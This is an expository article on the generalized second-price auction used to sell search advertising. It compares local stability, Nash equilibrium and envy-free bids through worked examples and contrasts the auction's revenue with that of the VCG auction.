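# Local stability of the generalized second-price auction

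## How the auction works and what a small change of bid does

Search engines use the generalized second-price auction (GSP) to sell the ranked advertisements on their results pages. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword, and the search engine ranks their ads from highest bid to lowest. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. Google introduced the design in February 2002, and its rival Overture, which became part of Yahoo, later switched to it. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* that Google Search and Microsoft Bing still use it to sell ads. Amazon, Expedia and Instacart sell placements the same way, according to Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024) in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*.

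A set of bids in such an auction is locally stable when no bidder gains by changing its bid just enough to move one position up or down, given the price it would actually pay there. Advertisers can change their bids whenever they like, so bids that are not locally stable are unlikely to last. In *Discrete Strategies in Keyword Auctions and Their Inefficiency for Locally Aware Bidders*, Markakis and Telelis (2010) studied "locally stable configurations" among bidders who act on local information, and proved limits on how much total value such configurations can lose.

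### Slots, clicks and prices

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*) and Varian (2005, *Position Auctions*) independently developed the standard model. A results page has a fixed number of ad positions, called slots, numbered from the top. Each slot has a click rate, which is the expected number of clicks on an ad there in a given period. The click rate is x₁ for slot 1, x₂ for slot 2 and so on, and higher slots have higher click rates. Each advertiser has a value per click, v, which is what one click is worth to it before subtracting the price. An advertiser that pays p per click in slot 1 therefore earns (v − p) × x₁, and an advertiser without a slot earns nothing.

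The model assumes that a slot's click rate does not depend on which ads appear in it or around it, and that a click is worth the same to an advertiser from any slot. If the value of a click varied by slot, it would be odd for search engines to collect a single bid per keyword while selling several slots. Edelman and colleagues defend the second assumption by citing a 2004 study by Nico Brooks, who found only moderate differences in purchase rates between slots. They also ignore the one-cent increment that search engines add to each price, and the minimum price that the last advertiser on the page pays when there is no lower bid. The GSP figures below leave out both as well.

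Their example has two slots and three advertisers, A, B and C, who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Slot 1 gets 200 clicks an hour and slot 2 gets 100. Suppose each advertiser bids its value. A takes slot 1 and pays B's bid of $4 for each of 200 clicks, or $800 an hour. B takes slot 2 and pays C's bid of $2 for each of 100 clicks, or $200 an hour. C gets no slot and pays nothing. After these payments, A is left with $1,200 an hour and B with $200.

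Economists usually compare the GSP with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction (VCG), which ranks the ads in the same way but charges each winner for the loss it causes the other bidders. If A left, B would move up to slot 1 and gain 100 clicks worth $4 each, and C would enter slot 2 and gain 100 clicks worth $2 each, so A pays $600. If B left, only C would gain, so B pays $200, as it does under the GSP. If b₂ and b₃ are the second and third highest bids, the VCG payment for slot 1 is b₂(x₁ − x₂) + b₃x₂. With more slots, the formula has more terms of the same kind.

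Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, describe a way to bill this click by click. The search engine charges A $4, which is B's bid, for every click on slot 1, and credits A with $2, the difference between B's bid and C's, for every click on slot 2. That makes $800 less $200, or $600 again. Under the GSP, A pays the charge and receives no credit. Edelman and colleagues prove that, for the same bids, no advertiser pays less under the GSP than under VCG. With a single slot, the two auctions are identical. VCG's attraction is that truthful bidding is optimal whatever the others do. Varian and Harris recall that Google seriously considered switching to it in the summer of 2002. Google shelved the plan because the existing auction was growing fast and took up its engineers' time, because VCG was harder to explain, and because advertisers would have had to raise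 their usual bids.

### A payoff made of flat steps

Under the GSP, an advertiser's own bid determines its slot, and another advertiser's bid determines the price it pays. The table shows what each advertiser in the example would earn at every possible bid if the other two kept bidding their values.

| Advertiser | Own bid | Slot | Price per click | Payoff per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (value $10) | below $2 | none | – | $0 |
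| A | $2 to $4 | 2 | $2 | $800 |
| A | above $4 | 1 | $4 | $1,200 |
| B (value $4) | below $2 | none | – | $0 |
| B | $2 to $10 | 2 | $2 | $200 |
| B | above $10 | 1 | $10 | −$1,200 |
| C (value $2) | below $4 | none | – | $0 |
| C | $4 to $10 | 2 | $4 | −$200 |
| C | above $10 | 1 | $10 | −$1,600 |

Truthful bids put all three on their highest step. They therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids at which no bidder gains by changing its own bid alone, to any slot. (Truthful bidding does not always pass: if slot 2 drew 199 clicks instead of 100, A would do better to bid $3 and take the cheaper slot.)

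Any bid by B between $2 and $10 buys the same 100 clicks at $2 each, so cutting its bid to $3.50 or raising it to $4.50 makes no difference to B. Varian notes that a slight change of bid normally affects neither position nor payment, and that a range of bids will therefore typically satisfy the equilibrium conditions. A slight change can matter if the bid is already within a cent or so of a neighbour's.

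B's bid does affect A, the advertiser one slot up, because it sets A's price per click. B's extra fifty cents costs A $100 an hour. A would prefer slot 2 only if B bid more than $6. At $6, A's profit is $800 an hour in either slot, from 200 clicks at $6 each or 100 clicks at $2 each. If A bids $10 and C bids $2, any bid by B from $2 to $6 gives a Nash equilibrium, and the search engine's hourly income from slot 1 ranges from $400 to $1,200. Bidding above $4 is risky for B, because if A dropped its bid to just under B's, B would move into slot 1 and pay more for a click than the click is worth to it.

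### Cents and slots

A "small" change of bid can mean a few cents or one slot, and a change that is small in one sense can be large in the other. In the example, B would have to raise its bid by more than $6 to climb one slot, but two cents would be enough if A were bidding $4.01. If five advertisers bid within a nickel of each other, the lowest could pass the other four by raising its bid a dime.

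The definition of local stability measures distance in slots because a change of bid is a meaningful test only if it is large enough to reach the next slot. Almost any set of bids would be stable against small changes in money. As long as no two bids are equal, a small enough change leaves every ad in its slot and the bidder's own price the same, however foolish the bids. For example, suppose C, who values a click at $2, bids $12 against A's $10 and B's $4. C then holds slot 1 and loses $8 on each of 200 clicks an hour, or $1,600 an hour. Lowering its bid by a few cents would not reduce that loss. Bidding below A would cut it to $200 an hour, and bidding below B would end it.

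### Why going up costs more than going down

Suppose B wants slot 1, where A pays $4 a click. B must outbid A's $10, and A then becomes the advertiser just below, so B pays $10 a click. A, however, can move down to slot 2 for the $2 a click that B pays now. It lowers its bid to between $2 and $4, and the next bid down is still C's $2. In Varian's formulation, a bidder moving up has to beat the bid of the slot's current occupant, while a bidder moving down has to beat only the price the occupant is paying.

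On a longer page, take the bidder in slot 3, and write b₂ for the second highest bid, b₄ for the fourth and so on. Local stability asks two things of this bidder's position:

- (v₃ − b₄)x₃ ≥ (v₃ − b₂)x₂, so that it does not gain by moving up;
- (v₃ − b₄)x₃ ≥ (v₃ − b₅)x₄, so that it does not gain by moving down.

The left-hand side is what the bidder earns now. Moving down shifts the bidder's price by one place in the list of bids, from b₄ to b₅. Moving up shifts it by two places, from b₄ to b₂, because b₃ is the bidder's own bid. The same two conditions, with the indices shifted, apply to the other slots, except that the top bidder cannot move up. The highest losing bidder faces only the condition on moving up. A Nash equilibrium also requires the corresponding conditions for slots further away.

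The difference between bid and price can protect a top bidder that pays very little. Suppose B bids $2.50 and the other bids stay the same. A now pays $2.50 a click, and B would prefer A's position at that price, since 200 clicks at $2.50 would leave it $300 an hour instead of $200. But B would have to pay $10 a click to take that position from A, so the bids are still locally stable.

### The penny chase under the first-price rule

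The flat steps come from the payment rule, and the first keyword auctions did not have them. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, began selling ads by a generalized first-price auction, in which each advertiser paid its own bid. Under that rule, an advertiser saves a cent per click for every cent it takes off its bid, until the next bidder takes the slot. An advertiser can therefore nearly always gain from a small change of bid.

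Edelman and colleagues apply it to their three advertisers. With C bidding $2, B needs only $2.01 to hold slot 2, and A then needs only $2.02 to hold slot 1. But B would rather have 200 clicks at $2.03 than 100 at $2.01, so it raises its bid, A answers with $2.04, and they keep outbidding each other by a cent. This stops when A reaches $3.00. B would have to bid $3.01 to take slot 1, which would earn it $198 an hour, and it can make $199 in slot 2 at $2.01. So B drops back to $2.01, A drops to $2.02, and the cycle starts again. The example has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each bidder settles on a single bid.

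Some Overture advertisers sped up the chase with an "autobid" system, which Ostrovsky and Edelman describe in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*. The advertiser entered the most it would pay, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to win the highest slot within that limit. If the bid was then more than a cent above the next one, the program lowered it to a cent above. When two such programs bid on one keyword, bids climbed slowly and dropped suddenly, a sawtooth pattern that appears throughout Overture's bid records from 2002 and 2003. If A has a fast program and B changes its bid once a day, B gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because A's program will outbid it at once. The search engine then collects about $2 a click however much A and B value their clicks, so Edelman and colleagues think the rule could be very bad for revenue.

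### What Google changed in 2002

Two Google employees, Salar Kamangar and Eric Veach, had been watching Overture and developed Google's version in the autumn of 2001. Varian explains in *The Economics of Internet Search* that advertisers paying their own bids would keep cutting them to the lowest amount that held their position, and that this monitoring would add load to Google's servers. Google therefore set the price at the next-highest bid automatically, since advertisers would have lowered it to that level anyway. Varian calls this an engineering decision that had nothing to do with Vickrey's auction theory, although Google's advertising material later invoked "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" to promote the auction. In its launch announcement, Google (2002) called the feature the "Discounter" and promised that advertisers would automatically "pay the lowest amount possible".

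With the Discounter, a bidder that intends to stay in its slot no longer has a reason to trim its bid, because bidding less does not lower its price. It still has a reason to compare slots, because a neighbouring slot may be more profitable than its own.

Google also changed the ranking from Overture's, which used bids alone, to one based on each bid multiplied by a quality score. At first, this score was just an estimate of how likely users were to click on the ad. *Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009) describes the price as the minimum necessary for the advertiser to keep its position. If B has a quality score of 3 and the others have a score of 1, B's $4 bid counts as 12 against A's 10, so B takes slot 1. B pays $3.33 a click, the amount that matches A's 10 when multiplied by 3. Google's help page for advertisers, *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, still describes the charge as the minimum needed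 to beat the ad immediately below, but adds that a wide lead over that ad may raise the price.

Fixed quality scores do not change the analysis. Edelman and colleagues show that one can multiply every bid and every value by the advertiser's score and then proceed as if there were no scores. The steps stay flat and only their edges move. But if scores vary from one search to the next, a bidder cannot tell exactly where the edge lies, and bidding a few cents more slightly raises its chance of ranking higher. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz show that enough of this randomness can give even the first-price auction a pure equilibrium. In their simplest case, two advertisers each value a click at $1 and the lower slot is half as visible as the upper one. Both settle on a bid of about 29 cents rather than repeatedly outbidding each other by a penny.

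## Local stability, Nash equilibrium and envy-freeness compared

Work on the GSP uses three conditions to decide whether a set of bids can last, each requiring that no advertiser would prefer another slot. Local stability considers only moves to neighbouring slots, while Nash equilibrium considers moves to any slot. Both use the price the advertiser would actually pay after moving. Envy-freeness is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it assumes a lower price for moving up. Every envy-free set of bids is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is locally stable, but the converses are false.

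### The inequalities

Suppose there are k slots, and bidder s holds slot s, values a click at vₛ and bids bₛ. This bidder pays bₛ₊₁ per click and earns (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ.

Markakis and Telelis define local stability for bidders who know only the prices of the slots just above and below their own, because finding out the rest costs time and money. For any slot s, the two conditions given earlier for slot 3 become:

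- (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − bₛ₋₁)xₛ₋₁ for moving up one slot;
- (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − bₛ₊₂)xₛ₊₁ for moving down one slot.

A bidder without a slot knows only the cost of getting onto the page, which is the last winner's bid, bₖ. Local stability requires that its value per click not exceed that bid. If bids are tied, a bidder considers the nearest slot it can reach. The definition allows the bidder in the last slot to prefer leaving the page. This makes no difference for conservative bidders, who never bid above their value and so never pay more than it. Markakis and Telelis add that the same idea fits any game whose outcome is a ranking, as long as a player can work out what it would get by moving up or down.

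A Nash equilibrium requires the same of every slot t, however far away:

- (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − bₜ)xₜ for every higher slot t;
- (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − bₜ₊₁)xₜ for every lower slot t.

In *Equilibrium Bids in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Börgers, Cox and colleagues (2008) write out two further requirements: no winner would do better without a slot, and no loser would gain by taking any slot.

Edelman and colleagues call a Nash equilibrium locally envy-free if every bidder below the top, including the highest loser, also satisfies:

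- (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − bₛ)xₛ₋₁.

The price on the right is now the bidder's own bid, which is what the advertiser one slot up pays. A bidder cannot get the higher slot at that price just by changing its own bid. Edelman and colleagues consider this case anyway because a bidder can raise its bid slightly, without paying more itself, to increase what the advertiser above pays. That advertiser's strongest response is to bid slightly less than the first bidder, which makes the two swap places. If the first bidder would gain from the swap, it has a reason to keep raising its bid, and the bids will not settle.

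With only one slot, envy-freeness requires the loser to bid at least its value. Suppose two advertisers value a click at $10 and $4 and bid $10 and $0. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the winner pays nothing, but it is not envy-free, because the loser would also want the slot for free. Edelman and colleagues point out that the condition excludes such implausible equilibria.

Varian starts from the prices instead. In his symmetric Nash equilibrium, each bidder likes its own slot at least as much as any other slot at the price its holder now pays:

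- (vₛ − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − bₜ₊₁)xₜ for every other slot t.

The equilibrium is called "symmetric" because all bidders face the same list of prices. Varian's definition covers every slot, while Edelman and colleagues add a condition only for the slot above. The two definitions still select the same bids.

| Condition | Slots considered | Price of a higher slot t | Price of a lower slot t |
|---|---|---|---|
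| Locally stable | one up, one down | bₜ | bₜ₊₁ |
| Nash equilibrium | all | bₜ | bₜ₊₁ |
| Envy-free | all | bₜ₊₁ | bₜ₊₁ |

### How the conditions nest

For lower slots, the envy-free and Nash inequalities are identical. For a higher slot t, the envy-free price is bₜ₊₁ and the Nash price is bₜ, which is at least as high because the auction ranks by bid. A bidder who does not want the slot at the lower price will not want it at the higher one, so envy-free bids are a Nash equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium is also locally stable, because the local conditions are the Nash conditions for the nearest slots. *Sponsored search auctions* (Maillé, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) describes local stability as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium.

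When advertisers A, B and C have values of $10, $4 and $2, and A bids $10 and C bids $2, B can bid from $2 to $6 in a Nash equilibrium. B earns $200 an hour in slot 2. In slot 1, at A's current price, which is B's bid, B would earn 200 times the difference between $4 and that bid. This is more than $200 if B bids less than $3, so B would envy A at those bids, and only bids from $3 to $6 are envy-free.

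In this example the locally stable bids and the Nash bids are the same. They always are when there are two slots and bidders are conservative. The bidder in slot 1 can skip a slot only by leaving the page, which earns it nothing. A losing bidder that is unwilling to pay the bid for slot 2 is also unwilling to pay the higher bid for slot 1. The two conditions can differ only when the page has at least three slots.

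### A bidder stuck in slot 3

In the following case, four advertisers compete for three slots with click rates of 100, 20 and 19. All four are conservative bidders.

| Slot | Clicks | Value per click | Bid | Price per click | Payoff now | Payoff one slot up | Payoff one slot down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $800 | – | $179 |
| 2 | 20 | $3 | $2.00 | $1.05 | $39 | $0 | $38 |
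| 3 | 19 | $20 | $1.05 | $1.00 | $361 | $360 | $0 |
| none | 0 | $1 | $1.00 | – | $0 | −$0.95 | – |

No bidder gains by moving one slot, so the bids are locally stable, but they are not a Nash equilibrium. The third bidder could bid just over $3 and take slot 1 at $3 a click. It would then earn $17 on each of 100 clicks, or $1,700, almost five times what it earns now.

Moving from slot 3 to slot 2 would bring this bidder one more click, worth $20, but it would double the price per click, so the bidder would pay $21 more in total. Moving from slot 3 to slot 1 would bring 81 more clicks for $281 more, or about $3.47 each. A bidder that knows only the price of the next slot up cannot tell that slot 1 is a good purchase. If it raised its bid gradually, it would reach slot 2 first, find itself a dollar worse off, and probably return to slot 3.

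The one-slot auction has no such trap. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, considers a bidder who compares each bid only with the next one up and the next one down. The object is worth $3.50 to this bidder, who can bid any whole number of dollars up to $7, and nobody gets the object if the top bids tie. Bids of $3 and $4 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, when the $4 bid wins and leaves the bidder fifty cents ahead. Bids of $4 and $5 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is $4, when the $5 bid wins at a loss. Every bid other than $4 has a better neighbour on the side nearer $4, so a bidder who keeps moving to a better neighbour always ends at $4.

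Zhang's comparisons hold whatever the rivals bid. With several slots, however, whether a higher bid increases a bidder's payoff depends on the rivals' bids and the click rates. A bidder may have to accept a lower payoff before reaching a much higher one, as when the third bidder's payoff falls from $361 to $360 and then rises to $1,700.

### Why checking neighbours is enough for envy-freeness

Varian proves that if no bidder envies the slot just above or just below its own, no bidder envies any slot. Write Pₛ for the total payment for slot s, which is bₛ₊₁xₛ. Bidder 1 does not want slot 2 at its current price, and bidder 2 does not want slot 1 at its current price. Together these two facts give:

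- v₁(x₁ − x₂) ≥ P₁ − P₂ ≥ v₂(x₁ − x₂).

The middle term is the extra payment for having slot 1 instead of slot 2. It is no more than the extra clicks are worth to bidder 1 and no less than they are worth to bidder 2. Since slot 1 has more clicks, v₁ must be at least v₂. For slots 2 and 3, the same reasoning gives:

- v₂(x₂ − x₃) ≥ P₂ − P₃ ≥ v₃(x₂ − x₃).

Hence v₂ is at least v₃, and the bidders are in order of value.

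Now suppose bidder 3 considers slot 1. The first line shows that P₁ − P₂ is at least v₂(x₁ − x₂), which is at least v₃(x₁ − x₂) because v₂ ≥ v₃. Adding P₂ − P₃ ≥ v₃(x₂ − x₃) makes P₂ cancel:

- P₁ − P₃ ≥ v₃(x₁ − x₃).

Moving up two slots would thus cost bidder 3 at least as much as the extra clicks are worth to it. The left-hand halves of the two lines imply, in the same way, that bidder 1 does not want slot 3. If the page has more slots, the proof only needs a longer chain of inequalities.

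This also explains why the two definitions of envy-freeness agree. In a Nash equilibrium, no bidder wants the slot below at its current price, and Edelman and colleagues also require that no bidder wants the slot above at its current price. All of Varian's inequalities follow from these two comparisons between neighbouring slots.

The argument needs click rates that strictly decrease down the page, a condition that the course handout *Paper Evaluation 1* includes. Suppose the click rates are 100, 100 and 50, the prices are $5, $5 and $2, and the three winners value a click at $6, $10 and $6. No bidder envies its neighbour, but the bidder in slot 1 earns $100 and would earn $200 in slot 3. Slots 1 and 2 have the same click rate and price, so the lack of envy between their bidders doesn't show which of them values a click more.

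The proof also fails at the prices bidders would actually pay. P₂ no longer cancels, because bidder 3 would pay b₂ per click for slot 2, while bidder 2 pays only b₃. The bidders also need not be in order of value. In the four-bidder example, the advertiser with a value of $20 is ranked below the one with a value of $3, so we cannot infer whether the third bidder wants slot 1 at $3 a click from the fact that the second does not. There is still envy between neighbours, however, because the third bidder would earn $379 instead of $361 if it had slot 2 at its current price of $1.05 a click.

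### A misprint in the published definition

In the published version of Markakis and Telelis's paper, the inequality for moving up uses a different price from the one above. When no bids are tied, the printed index refers to the bidder's own bid, bₛ, but it should refer to the bid of the higher slot's occupant, bₛ₋₁. This error turns the upward condition into the envy-free one.

The paper's results would make little sense with that price. With strictly decreasing click rates, the proof above would put all the winners in order of value, and conservative bidders could not lose any value at locally stable bids. Yet the paper is largely about how much value such bids can lose, and it includes numerical cases in which the bidders are ranked in exactly the reverse order. Its condition for bidders without a slot also uses the occupant's bid.

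Markakis and Telelis's slides for a talk on the paper use the occupant's bid in the definition, and a proof on the slides relies on that bid, so the published index is almost certainly a misprint. Both versions also contain a smaller mistake. For the bidder in slot 2, the formula for handling ties gives slot 2 itself as the slot to move up to, so it omits the comparison with slot 1 that the proof makes.

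### Incremental cost per click

Dividing the neighbouring inequalities by the difference in clicks gives limits on what each bidder's clicks can be worth:

- (Pₛ₋₁ − Pₛ)/(xₛ₋₁ − xₛ) ≥ vₛ ≥ (Pₛ − Pₛ₊₁)/(xₛ − xₛ₊₁).

Each fraction is an incremental cost per click, the extra payment divided by the extra clicks when a bidder moves up one slot at current prices. A bidder's value must be at least the incremental cost of its own slot and at most that of the next slot up. So at envy-free bids, the incremental cost never falls from one slot to the next one up. Varian explains that if it did, some advertiser would be passing up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones.

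When A, B and C bid their values, slot 2 costs $200 for 100 clicks, or $2 a click. Slot 1 costs $600 more for another 100 clicks, or $6 for each extra click. For no bidder to envy another, A's value must be at least $6 a click, B's between $2 and $6, and C's at most $2. The true values of $10, $4 and $2 all fit. If B bids only $2.50, A's total payment drops to $500 and the incremental cost of slot 1 drops to $3 a click. B's value would then have to be between $2 and $3, but it is $4, so B envies A.

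Varian turns the inequality into a simple rule that bidders should move up as long as their value exceeds the incremental cost of the next slot. He also graphs it, with clicks on the horizontal axis and total payment on the vertical axis. Each slot is a point, and the slope between two neighbouring points is the incremental cost. When bids are envy-free, the curve through the points gets steeper from left to right. A bidder's best slot is the point where a line with a slope equal to the bidder's value touches the curve from below.

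A search engine can see clicks and prices but not values, so the condition is useful for testing recorded bids. If incremental costs rise all the way up the page, the bids are envy-free for some set of values, but if they fall anywhere, no such set exists. Bids can pass this test without being envy-free at the advertisers' actual values. In the four-bidder example, the total payments for slots 1, 2 and 3 are $200, $21 and $19, and the incremental costs are about $2.24, $2 and $1, so the bids pass. Someone who saw only the bids and clicks, and assumed that nobody felt envy, would conclude that the third bidder valued a click at between $1 and $2, when the actual value is $20.

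Here is the highest value the third bidder could have under each condition, with the bids left as they are:

| Condition | Highest possible value per click | Slot that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Locally stable | $21.00 | 2 |
| Nash equilibrium | $3.47 | 1 |
| Envy-free | $2.00 | 2 |

Under Nash equilibrium, the limit comes from a slot two places away. Varian notes that the Nash limits on values depend on all the bids, whereas the envy-free limits depend only on the neighbours' bids.

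### An equilibrium in any order

Börgers and colleagues give an example of bids that are a Nash equilibrium but not envy-free. Three advertisers, who value a click at $16, $15 and $14, compete for three slots with 3, 2 and 1 clicks. One bids $11, another $9 and the third $7. The first two slots then cost $9 and $7 per click, and the last is free because there is no fourth bidder to set its price. The table shows what each advertiser would earn in each slot at those prices.

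| Value per click | Slot 1 at $9 | Slot 2 at $7 | Slot 3 at $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $21 | $18 | $16 |
| $15 | $18 | $16 | $15 |
| $14 | $15 | $14 | $14 |

All six ways of assigning the advertisers to the slots are Nash equilibria, including the one that puts the advertiser with the highest value at the bottom. Nobody gains by moving down, since payoffs in the table never rise from left to right. Moving up costs more than the prices in the table. An advertiser moving up to slot 2 would pay $9 a click and earn $14, $12 or $10, depending on its value, which is less than it earns in slot 3. Moving up to slot 1 would cost $11 a click and leave $15, $12 or $9, which is less than the same advertiser earns in either of the lower slots.

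None of the six is envy-free. At $9 a click, all three advertisers would choose slot 1, but only one can have it. Even when the advertisers are in order of value, the one with a value of $15 earns $16 in slot 2 and would earn $18 in slot 1 at the current price. The lack of envy-freeness also shows in the incremental cost of a click, which falls towards the top, from $14 for the second click to $13 for the third.

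The envy disappears if the advertisers are in order of value and the middle bid rises from $9 to $9.80. The third click then costs $15.40, an acceptable price for the advertiser who values a click at $16 but too much for the one who values it at $15.

All the bids in this example are below the bidders' values, so conservative bidding does not rule out the wrong order. Börgers and colleagues also prove a more general result that covers the standard model with distinct values. Besides the equilibrium that ranks advertisers by value, there is always a Nash equilibrium in which the top two are swapped.

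For example, B could bid $7, A $2.01 and C $2. B gets slot 1 for $2.01 a click. A earns $800 an hour in slot 2 and would earn only $600 if it outbid B, so it stays where it is. But B's bid is well above its $4 value, and A could raise B's price to almost $7 a click by bidding just under $7, without changing A's own slot or price.

### Slots and advertisers as a matching market

Edelman and colleagues connect envy-free bids to the assignment game, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik studied in 1972. Here, the two sides to be matched are slots and advertisers. A slot with x clicks and an advertiser who values each click at v produce a joint value of xv, which the advertiser's payment divides between them. An assignment is stable if no advertiser and slot that are not matched with each other could both do better by pairing up at some new payment.

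The outcome of every locally envy-free equilibrium is a stable assignment. The reverse is also true if there are more advertisers than slots. A stable assignment can be turned into bids by having the top advertiser bid its value and every other advertiser bid the payment per click of the slot above it. The GSP then charges the payments in the assignment. The extra advertiser is necessary because its bid sets the price of the last slot. Without it, the GSP charges nothing for that slot, while a stable assignment may put a positive price on it.

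Varian describes the same outcomes as a competitive equilibrium. If the search engine fixed the current price of each slot and let advertisers choose, each would pick the slot it already has.

In the example from Börgers and colleagues, all three advertisers would pick slot 1. Suppose the advertiser with a value of $16 holds that slot at $9 a click and the advertiser with a value of $15 holds slot 2. The $15 advertiser would pay $9.01 for slot 1, and the slot would bring in more, so the assignment is not stable. But an advertiser can't propose that deal in the GSP. To get slot 1, the $15 advertiser has to outbid $11, and it then pays $11. This is why an assignment can be a Nash equilibrium even though both sides of a possible match would gain from switching to it.

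### A range of envy-free bids

For the bidders below slot 1, Varian's inequalities put each bid within a range that depends on the next bid down:

- vₛ(xₛ₋₁ − xₛ) + bₛ₊₁xₛ ≤ bₛxₛ₋₁ ≤ vₛ₋₁(xₛ₋₁ − xₛ) + bₛ₊₁xₛ.

When C bids $2, 200 times B's bid must be between $600 and $1,200, so B's bid must again be between $3 and $6. B is indifferent between its own slot and A's when it bids $3, and A is indifferent between the two slots when B bids $6.

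The November 2006 draft of Varian's paper equates local envy-freeness with the lowest bids in this range. This does not match the definition in Edelman and colleagues' paper, an inequality that every bid from $3 to $6 satisfies. They do construct one equilibrium at the lower end, where each bidder below the top is indifferent about moving up. But their theorem states that every other locally envy-free equilibrium brings the search engine at least as much revenue, so they allow for others. Their paper also says that Varian's symmetric equilibria are the same as their locally envy-free equilibria.

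Markakis and Telelis also explain local envy-freeness as a bidder being indifferent between its own slot and the one above, but this is true only of the lowest bids. Maillé and colleagues use the two names for a single class of equilibria, which follows from the inequalities. Within that class, A's hourly bill can be anything from $600 to $1,200.

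## Truthful bidding and the choice among stable outcomes

Truthful bids in the GSP are stable only if clicks fall steeply enough from one slot to the next. When A, B and C bid their values of $10, $4 and $2, and the slots draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, no bidder gains by changing slots. Edelman and colleagues then raise the click rate of slot 2 to 199. A still earns $1,200 an hour in slot 1, where it pays B's bid of $4 for each of 200 clicks. If A bid $3 instead, it would drop to slot 2, pay C's bid of $2 for each of 199 clicks and earn $1,592, because it would lose only one click, worth $10, and pay $402 less.

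### When truthful bids are stable

Moving up from truthful bids never pays. The bidder would have to pay the bid of the advertiser it displaces, who values a click at least as much as it does. Bidder s has no reason to move down one slot as long as:

- (vₛ − vₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (vₛ − vₛ₊₂)xₛ₊₁.

For A, this means $6 × 200 must be at least $8 × x₂, so the truthful bids are stable if slot 2 draws no more than 150 clicks.

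When bids are truthful, local stability, Nash equilibrium and envy-freeness are equivalent. The current price of the slot above is the bidder's own bid, so a truthful bidder would earn nothing there and cannot envy it. If no bidder prefers the slot below either, then no bidder envies a neighbour, which implies that no bidder envies anyone else on the page.

With 200 and 199 clicks an hour, B's truthful bid of $4 makes it worthwhile for A to move down to slot 2. Slot 2 costs $398 an hour when C bids $2. For the bids to be envy-free, the one extra click in slot 1 must cost at least $4, its value to B, and at most $10, its value to A. A must therefore pay between $402 and $408 an hour, which means B must bid between $2.01 and $2.04. With 200 and 100 clicks, the range for B's bid is $3 to $6, which includes B's true value.

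So in the first case, the bids will last only if B shades its bid, meaning that it bids below its value. B gains nothing from shading while A stays in slot 1. But once A bids $3, B moves to slot 1, where it earns $200 an hour instead of $398. B can get slot 2 back by bidding less than $3, but A will want slot 2 again unless B's new bid is $2.04 or less.

### The lowest envy-free payments

The lower end of the envy-free range has a special property: each advertiser pays exactly what it would pay under VCG if everyone bid truthfully. To prove this, suppose there are k slots and more than k bidders, and let Pₛ again be the total payment for slot s. The highest losing bidder does not envy the last slot, so Pₖ is at least vₖ₊₁xₖ. No winner envies the slot above its own, so Pₛ − Pₛ₊₁ is at least vₛ₊₁(xₛ − xₛ₊₁). Adding these inequalities from the bottom of the page up to slot s gives:

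- Pₛ ≥ vₛ₊₁(xₛ − xₛ₊₁) + vₛ₊₂(xₛ₊₁ − xₛ₊₂) + … + vₖ₊₁xₖ.

The right-hand side is the truthful VCG payment, since each term is what one lower bidder would gain by moving up a slot if the bidder in slot s left. So no bidder pays less at envy-free bids than under truthful VCG.

It remains to find envy-free bids that charge no more than this. Let the highest loser bid its value, and let every winner below the top bid:

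- bₛ = vₛ(1 − xₛ/xₛ₋₁) + bₛ₊₁(xₛ/xₛ₋₁).

These bids make each bidder indifferent between its own slot and the one above, which turns all the inequalities into equalities. Each bid is a weighted average of the bidder's own value and the next bid down, so it lies between the two, and the bids are in the right order. Nobody wants to move down either, because each extra click that slot s gets over the slot below costs vₛ₊₁, and bidder s values a click at least that much. The top bidder can bid its value, since nobody pays that bid.

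For example, suppose the four advertisers from the previous section, who value a click at $20, $10, $3 and $1, compete for three slots with the same click rates of 100, 20 and 19. Slot 3 costs $19. Slot 2 has one more click, worth $3 to the third bidder, so it costs $22. Slot 1 has another 80 clicks, worth $10 each to the second bidder, so it costs $822. The search engine collects $863. At the locally stable bids in the previous section, where the $20 advertiser was stuck in slot 3, it collected only $240.

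### Revenue under the two auctions

The GSP never charges less than VCG for the same bids. But advertisers have a reason to bid below their value under the GSP and none under VCG, so revenue shouldn't be compared at equal bids. The table compares hourly revenue in the two versions of the example, assuming that all bidders are conservative.

| Auction and bids | 200 and 100 clicks | 200 and 199 clicks |
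|---|---|---|
| GSP, truthful bids | $1,000 | $1,198 (unstable) |
| VCG, truthful bids | $800 | $800 |
| GSP, highest envy-free bids | $1,000 | $806 |
| GSP, lowest envy-free bids | $800 | $800 |
| GSP, lowest Nash equilibrium | $400 | $790 |

With 200 and 199 clicks, the GSP appears to earn almost $400 more than VCG if everyone is truthful. At envy-free bids, the difference is at most $6. (VCG earns $800 in both columns only because B's value happens to be twice C's.)

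If bidders need not be conservative, C could bid $4 and B could bid $7, and the slots with 200 and 100 clicks would bring in $1,800. This is the most revenue an envy-free equilibrium can earn, and Varian proves that no Nash equilibrium can earn more. In his ranking, the lowest-revenue envy-free equilibrium earns the same as VCG, and the lowest-revenue Nash equilibrium generally earns less.

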